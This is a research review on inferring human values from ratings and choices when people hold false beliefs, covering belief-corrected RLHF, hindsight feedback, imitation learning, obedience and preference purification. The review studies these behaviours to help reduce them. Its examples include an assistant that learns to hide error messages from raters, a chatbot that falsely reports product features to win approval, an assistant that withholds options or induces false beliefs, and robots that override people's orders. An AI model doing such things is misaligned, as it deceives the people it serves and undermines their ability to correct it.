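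Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge". Separate buttons for "I can't tell" and "I don't mind" would be more informative, because someone who can't tell which program works may care a lot about the answer. But these buttons help only when raters realise they can't judge the work. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people more often said they were 100% confident in a wrong answer after the model's training than before it.

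## What reduces the damage when the learner is unsure what a person knew?

Developers can deal with mistakes that raters don't notice in two ways. They can work out what the rater believed and interpret the rating accordingly, so that approval of the robot hand counts as approval of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it. Or they can correct the belief before asking for a rating, as OpenAI did by adding lines to the scene.

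### Interpreting ratings in light of beliefs

Lang and colleagues asked how much a learner could infer if it knew exactly what a rater believed after seeing each log. They prove (Theorem 5.2) that unlimited comparisons would then fix the value of every possible course of events, apart from two gaps. One is a constant added to all the values, which makes no difference to which behaviour is best. The other, which they call the ambiguity, contains every change G′ to the values that some reward function could produce and for which

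Σ B(s′ | o) × G′(s′) = 0 for every observation o

Such a change averages out to nothing under the rater's beliefs, so it leaves all the ratings the same.

In the CUDA example, a success message looks the same whether or not the assistant discarded its error messages. Suppose a rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her ratings then depend only on the average of their values, which is 11. Values of 11 and 11 fit, but so do 1 for a normal success and 21 for a success with errors hidden. A learner that inferred the second pair would train the assistant to hide errors, even though the learner had a perfect model of her beliefs. In the NumPy example there is no such ambiguity, so her ratings determine the values.

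Lang and colleagues tried this on both examples with a simulated rater whose beliefs they gave to the learner:

| Task | Rater's belief | Ordinary RLHF | Learner that knows the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, installs 50% of the time | 50% chance that a log without CUDA hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, installs 10% of the time | 90% chance of the same | Tries CUDA, shows errors | Stops after the drivers |
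| NumPy | 90% chance that silence means success | Skips NumPy | Installs it without the long log |
| NumPy | 10% chance of the same | Produces the long log | Installs it without the long log |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, while the learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in the last three. Lang and colleagues attribute its success in the second case to luck, because the ambiguity there could have misled it. They also construct an example in which some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

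Real developers would know a rater's beliefs only roughly. If the ambiguity is zero and the error about beliefs is small enough, Lang and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.4) that

error in the values ≤ error in the beliefs × size of the values × Q

where Q depends on the task and on what the rater believes. Q can be large. Suppose a rater values a program with a security hole 5 units less than a safe one. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a program has a hole, it looks 2.5 units worse to her than one she is sure is safe. A learner that puts her estimate at 45% will infer a difference of 2.5 / 0.45 = 5.6, which is nearly right. But if she thinks the chance is only 10%, the program looks 0.5 units worse, and a learner that puts her estimate at 5% will infer a difference of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Both learners are wrong by five percentage points, but the mistake matters much more when the rater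 hardly suspected a problem.

The limit also grows with the size of the values, so it is of little use when large values nearly cancel out, as they did for patient B.

### Beliefs about features

Surveys like Handel and Kolstad's could supply some of a rater's beliefs, but nobody has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of computer commands. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program works. Each feature is present to some degree, its strength, and the person likes or dislikes it by some amount, its reward:

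true value = Σ real strength × reward

rating = Σ strength the rater believes × reward

Suppose only two features matter, and two programs both work but have a security hole. The rater notices the hole only in program B:

| Program | Real strengths (works, hole) | Strengths the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2 |

A learner that knows these beliefs can infer from program A's rating that working is worth 3. That rating alone doesn't constrain the value of a hole, which could even be +100. Adding program B's rating gives 3 + hole = −2, so a hole is worth −5. The learner can then correct program A's rating from 3 to −2. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs would see two programs with identical features and different ratings, and might average the ratings to 0.5.

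Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values. This happens if the real features of every possible piece of work can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater believed were present in the work they saw. Raters can therefore miss some security holes as long as they recognise one somewhere, but if they never do, more ratings won't remove the ambiguity.

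Developers are unlikely to know exactly which features a rater has in mind, so Lang and Forré also consider substitutes for the rater's true belief model. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the other allows. Lang and Forré prove that if a substitute covers the rater's model and is also complete, any rewards that fit the ratings under the substitute will give the right values.

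For example, a developer could replace "has a hole" with two narrower features, "leaks passwords" and "lets strangers run commands". This model covers the original, because it can give both features a reward of −5. But it isn't complete if the rater has only noticed holes of the second kind, because the ratings then contain no information about leaked passwords. The more flexible model therefore needs more varied ratings.

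Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT. The activity inside one model would represent the real features of a piece of work, and a second version would represent the features as the rater understands them. Developers would fit rewards to the ratings using the second version, then apply those rewards to the first.

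The hard part is getting the second version to miss whatever the rater misses. Lang and Forré propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable copy. They warn that a prompt might change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. In Zhang's role-playing tests, many models identified that a character hadn't understood a secret but used the secret anyway, which is another reason to doubt that prompting would work.

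Lang and Forré have a simpler suggestion for cases where the rater's only problem is missing information. While the reward model is learning from the ratings, developers could show it only what the rater saw, and let it read everything afterwards. Lang and Forré haven't tested any of these ideas.

The learner may also have to estimate facts that it can't see. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers systems that see a user's words and clicks but not the user's beliefs or goals. Estimating the hidden facts from the whole history lets a learner distinguish situations that currently look identical. Whether it then infers rewards more accurately depends on how good the estimates are and how many preference comparisons it has.

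### Rating after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, try to give raters better information about how a chatbot's advice would turn out. Someone who rates the advice as soon as they receive it has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user would do next and what would happen, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before giving feedback.

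Their main test was a simulated shop. A customer who needed, say, a television with 8K resolution could buy one of three products or none. The chatbot could see a full list of features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and compared the chatbot's performances, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true utility as follows:

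- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, both rose. In one case where no television had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

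Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service once after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
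| Rate of regret, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

People tested the finished chatbots in this study, but a language model gave the feedback used to train them. The researchers also gave the participants a clear requirement, and it was easy to check whether a product met it.

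Even an imperfect simulator can remove the chatbot's incentive to mislead, as long as nothing the chatbot says affects the simulated facts, because it then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But if the simulator predicts that a harmful diet will do no harm, raters will approve of advice to follow the diet, and the chatbot can learn to give that advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need more sophisticated simulation.

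Developers can also help raters check the system's work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the results so far as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that points out errors, did better than people working alone, but people working with it did no better than the model by itself. Debates between AI systems helped human judges only when the debaters had information that the judges lacked. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything, or letting raters question the system about what it did. The second idea requires a way to find out what information the system actually has, which they consider an unsolved problem.

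### Asking what the designer expected

The people who write a robot's instructions can be mistaken too. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has confused the two. Any reward function that looks right to her will therefore make the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that works both in the world as the designer imagines it and in the real one.

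This example depends on her being able to reward only the pressing of a switch. Rewards in the framework attach to actions, and the robot can't act once it has reached either end state. If she could reward the safe state itself, the robot would get there despite her mistake.

Mechergui and Sreedharan recommend that the robot try to meet the designer's expectations, which they define as limits on how often it should be in certain states. An expectation such as "never enter the unsafe state" means the same thing whichever switch leads there. The robot treats her reward function as evidence of her expectations, works out which ones could have led her to write it, and asks her about them. It should also recognise when it can't meet them.

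Asking her to list every expectation at the start would be slow, and she might leave out things she wrongly thought impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared their method with existing ones on standard simulated problems.

### Knowing when to ask

Keeping several explanations open is useful even when the data can't decide between them, because a learner that is already sure of the answer has little reason to ask. Suppose an assistant is going to order 250 lunches for the woman who always eats at shop X, and asking her would cause 0.1 units of annoyance. After ten lunches, the naive learner puts the probability that she prefers Y at only 0.00005. It expects to lose about 0.01 units in total by ordering from X, so it won't ask. The learner that allowed for a false belief puts the probability at 0.49 and expects to lose about 122 units, so asking is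 worthwhile.

The right explanation may also be missing from the learner's list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a robot arm carrying a cup. A person keeps pushing the arm down because they want the cup close to the table, but the robot has no hypothesis about distance from the table. An ordinary learner would look for the hypothesis that fits best, even if it fits badly.

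Bobu and colleagues' learner estimates β along with the person's values:

P(values, β | action) ∝ P(action | values, β) × P(values, β)

If the person's actions look close to random under every hypothesis, the estimate of β falls. The robot can take this as a sign that it doesn't understand what the person wants, and rely less on what it has inferred.

The lunch shops show when this works. Suppose the learner again considers only that one shop is worth 2 to the woman and the other 1. In the first row below, she goes wherever her colleagues are going, which the learner hasn't thought of. In the second, she thinks Y is closed. The table gives the probability of each sequence of lunches if she prefers X:

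| What she does | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five lunches at each shop | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0000002 |
| Ten lunches at X | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

If she eats five lunches at each shop, the best fit is β = 0 whether the learner assumes she prefers X or Y, so it would detect that neither hypothesis explains her behaviour. Ten lunches at X would instead make it more confident in the wrong explanation. A low β is therefore a useful warning, but a high β doesn't show that the learner's model of the person is correct.

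Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's behavior fairly well without having the right hypothesis, and mistake the remaining misfit for slight noise. This becomes more likely as the robot considers more hypotheses, because one of them will usually come close. They think the robot would need much more, and more varied, input from the person to find the error. For the woman at shop X, that input could come from a day when a friend tells her that Y is open.

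### An assistant that hides things

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant that shares a person's goals should sometimes reveal less than it can, even though the person's ignorance causes trouble. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. They found three reasons for the assistant to limit what the person sees.

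An AI assistant may hide information from a user because it has no other way to communicate what it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software. Its best option is then to remove the incompatible versions from the list. If it could tell her which versions work, it wouldn't need to hide any, although she would have to spend time reading the message and might misunderstand it.

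The assistant may also mislead her to learn what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers designed for ordinary processing, and the assistant will later have to choose between one of these and a computer designed for graphics. It can make one of her current options look like a graphics computer and see which she picks. Her choice is good evidence about her values, but the assistant gets it by giving her a false belief. The assistant no longer has this reason to mislead her if she can tell it what she prefers.

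Finally, less information can make a decision easier. In another example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. If she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the average results are

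with the summary: 4 × 0.982 = 3.93

with the manual: ½ × (1 × 0.731) + ½ × (7 × 0.999) = 3.86

The manual does slightly worse because she often makes the wrong choice when the settings differ by only 1. This result depends on the Boltzmann formula accurately describing her mistakes.

In simulations with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant had more reason to hide products when it had more private information or when the person chose more randomly. But hiding too many products wasted what the person knew.

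Hiding options carries an extra risk when the learner is still unsure of someone's values. If an assistant hides shop Y because it thinks the woman prefers X, she will keep buying lunch at X, which will seem to confirm the assistant's guess. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they are withholding information and let people override the decision.

### Tests with real people

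The largest experiment on modelling people's beliefs about an AI system was about teamwork, not values. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) recruited nearly 1,000 people, 400 of whom played a game in which a person and a program had to reach matching targets without talking. Programs that considered how people would interpret the programs' movements coordinated with people better than four other kinds of program did.

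The same study shows how hard such beliefs are to predict. When programs did not choose movements to reveal their goals, people identified those goals only 55 to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing. People did much better when programs did choose such movements. In this setting, changing what people believed helped make those beliefs easier to predict, so the two strategies can work together.

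None of the studies in this section took ratings from real people, corrected them for what those people believed and trained a system on the result. The remedies differ in what they would need and how far researchers have tested them:

| Remedy | What it needs | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings for the rater's beliefs (Lang and colleagues) | Good estimates of the beliefs, and ratings that leave little ambiguity | Simulated rater |
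| Build a belief model from foundation models (Lang and Forré) | A model that misses what the rater misses, and a rater who sometimes spots each kind of problem | None |
| Collect feedback after simulated outcomes (Liang and colleagues) | A good simulator of people's decisions and their results | Simulated raters in training, then 200 people using the chatbots |
| Ask about expectations (Mechergui and Sreedharan) | A model of what the designer believes about the robot, and time to answer questions | Standard simulated problems |
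| Notice when no hypothesis fits (Bobu and colleagues) | Behaviour varied enough to expose the misfit | People demonstrating movements to a robot arm and correcting it |

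## When is a real preference wrongly put down to ignorance?

A learner that allows for mistakes can misread deliberate choices as mistakes. Suppose the designers of a lunch assistant assume that nearly everyone prefers healthy food, which shop Y sells. The assistant starts 90% sure that a woman prefers Y to shop X, and it gives a 50% chance that she wrongly thinks Y is closed. After she eats ten lunches in a row at X, the assistant is still 90% sure that she prefers Y, because the false belief explains the lunches at least as well as a taste for X does.

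Then a friend tells her that Y is open, and she goes to X five more times. If the assistant assumes that she now knows, the probability that she prefers Y falls to 0.06. If it instead allows a 50% chance that she didn't take in what the friend said, the probability stays at 0.88. Designers can always add another excuse like this, so they can keep almost any assumption about what people want, whatever the evidence.

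### Experts who know more than the learner

A learner can only judge a person's belief false by comparing it with the learner's own information, which may be incomplete. If the woman avoids Y because she has heard that it failed a hygiene inspection, and the assistant has no record of the inspection, she will look ignorant even though she is better informed than the assistant. Rambachan's bail study allowed for the possibility that judges noticed things in the courtroom that weren't in the records.

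The problem also affects imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions without inferring values. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who see more than the imitator does. For example, a human driver may know more about a traffic scene than a car's sensors can detect. In the paper's simplest example, one of five levers is correct throughout each episode. The expert knows which one and nearly always pulls it. The imitator sees only the pulls and some unreliable feedback about whether each was right.

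In the recordings, the expert's last pull is an excellent guide to the next. But when the imitator acts alone, its first pull is a guess. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 96% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, and the feedback is accurate 70% of the time. The imitator tries lever 1, and the feedback is negative:

| How the imitator treats its own guess | Weight for lever 1 | Weight for the other four | Probability that lever 1 is correct |
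|---|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had made it | 0.96 × 0.3 = 0.288 | 4 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.028 | 0.91 |
| As a guess | 0.3 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 0.10 |

An imitator that draws conclusions from its own actions becomes more certain that lever 1 is right every time it pulls it, even if all the feedback is negative. In some of Swamy and colleagues' simulations, such imitators were still repeating their first guess after 2,000 steps, so they were right in only one episode in five. Imitators that drew no conclusions from their own actions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

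But some of what a record leaves out was unknown to the experts too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Pricing experts know about seasonal patterns and events that the dataset omits, but ticket prices also reflect changes in operating costs that the experts didn't know about when they set their profit margins. A high price may therefore reflect good judgement about a festival or just a rise in fuel costs.

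Shao and colleagues separate the two by assuming that cost changes simply add to the price and that their effects are unrelated after k steps. Anything that happened at least k steps ago then gives no information about today's cost change. The learner looks for a pricing rule that satisfies

average of (observed price − price under the rule), given the history up to k steps ago = 0

This method did better than earlier ones in simulations. Shao and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, it is generally impossible to identify what the expert would do.

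An imitator can also misread an expert when no information is hidden from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the light may learn to brake only when it is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving well but is useless on the road. The paper also cites an experiment in a realistic driving game, where giving an imitator information about the car's recent path improved its predictions of recorded driving but nearly doubled its collisions. Swamy and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to unfamiliar situations rather than hidden information.

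The remedy is similar to telling the woman that Y is open. If someone switched the light on and the driver didn't brake, the light couldn't be the reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues train an imitator to act on many combinations of possible causes. They then find the right combination by asking the expert about situations where the combinations lead to different actions, or by trying the combinations out. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each version of the problem has so far needed its own fix, unless developers can keep consulting the expert.

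### Raters with different needs

People who rate AI systems may also have reasons that the learner can't observe. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content.

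Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and vote against mentioning the grant, while the other 20% have low incomes and vote for it. With β = 1, a learner built to assume that everyone has the same values will infer that leaving the grant out is worth log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units more than mentioning it. It will treat the low-income students' votes as random errors, although those students voted for what they needed. If reading about the grant makes a high-income student 1 unit worse off and a low-income student 20 units better off, mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average.

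With more than two options, the outcome depends on a voting rule that the developers probably didn't know they were using. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count:

Borda count of a = average, over all options b, of the probability that a rater prefers a to b

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each option any score. For example, suppose 60% of students prefer an answer about merit scholarships to one about both kinds of aid, and like an answer about the Pell Grant alone least. The other 40% like the answer about both best and the one about scholarships alone least. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, which don't affect the order, gives these results:

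| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Merit scholarships only | 60% against both kinds, 60% against Pell Grant only | 60% |
| Both kinds of aid | 40% against scholarships only, 100% against Pell Grant only | 70% |
| Pell Grant only | 40% against scholarships only, 0% against both kinds | 20% |

The answer about both kinds of aid wins, although most students prefer the one about scholarships. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a Borda count can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. If the developers had left out the third answer, which is nobody's favourite, the answer about scholarships would have won. The low-income students do better here only because the developers happened to include that third answer.

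Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, since the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons alone, because a vote records which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Their method gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful the answers were and others judged how harmless they were. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two. They then built a cautious reward model by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. One version of it scored the harmful answer higher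 on 13% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, down from 68%.

A wide range is a useful warning, but developers can't tell from it why raters disagree. Raters may have different needs, some may be misinformed, and others may have no opinion. Coyne's distinction between the roles of raters also matters here. If raters are supposed to apply the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them freely. If they represent the public, Coyne argues, agreement between raters is the wrong test of quality, and the raters need to be a representative sample, which the chatbot's users were not.

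### Obeying and overriding

Even when a learner knows who is speaking, it has to decide whether they meant what they said. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and can either follow it or do something else. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot wants the same outcome as the person but has to infer their values from the orders. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys is

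average of (value of what the robot does − value of what the person ordered)

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the action with the highest expected value does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. It can always choose to obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. Always obeying is best only if the person never gives a wrong order. The less rational the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding them, though it also learns their values more slowly.

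These results hold only if the robot has the right model of the person's possible values and mistakes. Suppose the woman now orders lunch through an assistant, and asks for Y on 73% of days and X on 27%. If Y is always worth 2 to her and X is always worth 1, the Boltzmann formula gives these proportions with β = 1. Her orders for X are then slips, and she gains an average of 0.27 units per lunch if the assistant always buys from Y. But she might never make a slip. On 27% of days, X might serve a soup that makes it worth 3 to her. An assistant that doesn't know about the soup would see the same proportions and still always buy from Y, and she would lose an average of 0.27 units per lunch.

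Simulations by Milli and colleagues had similar results. Robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to a person obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models also included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots more complex models of what people might care about. They also point out that a robot can't follow an order if none of the values in its model would make that order the best choice.

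They also propose a test of whether a robot's model includes the right features. If it does, a robot that acts on the values that make the person's orders most likely should nearly always agree with the person's first order. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks whether its estimate from each order alone would have led it to do what the person asked. If it often wouldn't have, the robot keeps obeying. This helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. The simulations assumed that people make random errors, so they don't show how well the test would work for someone with a lasting false belief.

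A person may also be unable to correct a robot that is too sure of itself. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the person can put a block on top or at the side. Only the side is right for the shape they want, while either place is right for the other shape. The robot interprets each move as if the person were working alone. If it starts with probability b for the right shape, then even when it assumes that the person never makes a mistake, a block at the side raises this only to

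2b / (1 + b)

At b = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still finishes the wrong shape. It does the same if the person puts the block on top instead. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither move will stop it from finishing that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by having the robot assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. In the class of tasks they study, this lets a person communicate any goal in a single move, whatever the robot believed at the start.

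### Wants shaped by a lack of options

People can also sincerely express a preference that they would not have had with more options. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such cases under the name "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for the wider point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences.

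Suppose the woman uses a wheelchair, and after years of being unable to get up the steps to Y, she has lost interest in eating there. X is worth 2 to her and Y is worth 1, but Y would have been worth 3 if she had always been able to get in. The owner of Y asks an AI system whether a ramp would benefit her. It would gain her nothing by her present values, but one unit per lunch by the values she would have had. If she were told about a new ramp and kept going to X, that would be evidence that ignorance wasn't why she chose X, but not that the steps had no effect on her tastes.

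The argument for using the values she would have had is that her present values no longer reveal the harm, because it has lasted so long. An owner could justify never building a ramp by waiting until wheelchair users stopped wanting to come in. The argument against is that nobody can observe what she would have valued if she had always had access, and the learner would have to choose which of many imaginary lives to consult. A person may also have good reasons for changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who practise an art form to appreciate it better, and it would be strange to treat their new taste as a distortion.

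One proposal is for AI systems to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for someone who is still learning the facts or finding out what they enjoy. They doubt it works when a person's values themselves change, because the new values needn't be any more informed or rational than the old ones. A system that served only present preferences might manipulate people into wanting something else. Combining a person's past, present and future preferences would require weighting them, and it isn't obvious how.

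The woman's present tastes are a good guide to what she should have for lunch today, but a poor guide to the value of a ramp that would let her enter more places, because she formed them without it. The ramp would also leave her free to keep going to X. This reasoning doesn't settle cases in which adding one option removes another.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Economists who want to measure people's welfare face the same question. Many of them treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes, and use that as the standard for welfare, a method called preference purification. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

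Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that removing these limits might not leave a single consistent set of preferences. They imagine a man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently. They ask whether the cake's position would stop mattering to Joe if he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Nothing in those abilities implies that it would. Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person, without explaining how that agent reasons.

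They also cite an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they owned it and were deciding whether to sell, but at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that other mistakes are uncontroversial. If two suppliers sell identical energy, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price.

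The woman's belief that Y is closed is closer to the energy tariff than to the mug, since anyone can check whether the shop is open. An employee's belief that a health plan covers more doctors can also be checked. But correcting a mistaken belief doesn't determine what the person will then want. Even if the woman knew that both shops were open, she might still order from whichever one her phone listed first.

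Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. Under their rule, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose one student has both of the median valuations for the mug, one when she owns it and the other when she is choosing between it and money. In either situation, she would take the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug. At $5, she would keep a mug she owned but otherwise take the money, so the rule doesn't rank the two options. The rule never overrules a consistent choice, but it doesn't always give an assistant enough guidance to act.

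The rule also depends on what counts as available. If Y is open and the woman never goes there, the rule ranks X above Y, even if she thinks Y is closed. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting aside choices made when something impaired a person's ability to notice or process information. If an economist set aside the ten lunches for this reason, the rule would give no ranking until the woman chose with the right information. Somebody still has to decide which choices to set aside, and a learner could set aside too many to avoid an unwanted result. In his later paper *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim no longer fully agrees with all of these earlier positions.

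Defenders of purification have replies to Infante and colleagues. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner rational agent if it rests on whether a person's attitudes fit together (structural rationality) rather than on how the person reasons. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people, not as what makes it good. On this view, a false belief is a reason to trust a choice less, even if no one can work out what the person would have chosen without it. Thaler and Sunstein point out that someone has to put the cake somewhere. An assistant likewise has to list the shops in some order, so it will influence the woman even if it declines to judge.

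Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems because people construct them from deeper values and reasons. They want a general-purpose assistant to meet standards for good assistants that society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would admit what it doesn't know about a person's values, help them make an informed choice, and not pretend to know the best answer when the options are hard to compare. For the woman at shop X, this would presumably mean telling her that Y is open and then ordering from wherever she says.

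That seems right whenever asking is possible, but it doesn't remove the need to infer what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences. It would also have to judge when a request goes against the user's own values, and it could be wrong about that in all the ways it can be wrong about a person's ignorance.

Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments were inconsistent. The proposal is to estimate how much the patient misjudged probabilities and how much more weight they gave to losses than to gains, remove both effects, and act on the preferences that remain. Some correction may be unavoidable, since it may be impossible to follow inconsistent answers literally. Correcting the probabilities assumes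 only that the patient would want to get the odds right, but removing the extra weight on losses assumes that their fear of ending up worse off was a mistake, when it may have been what they cared about most.
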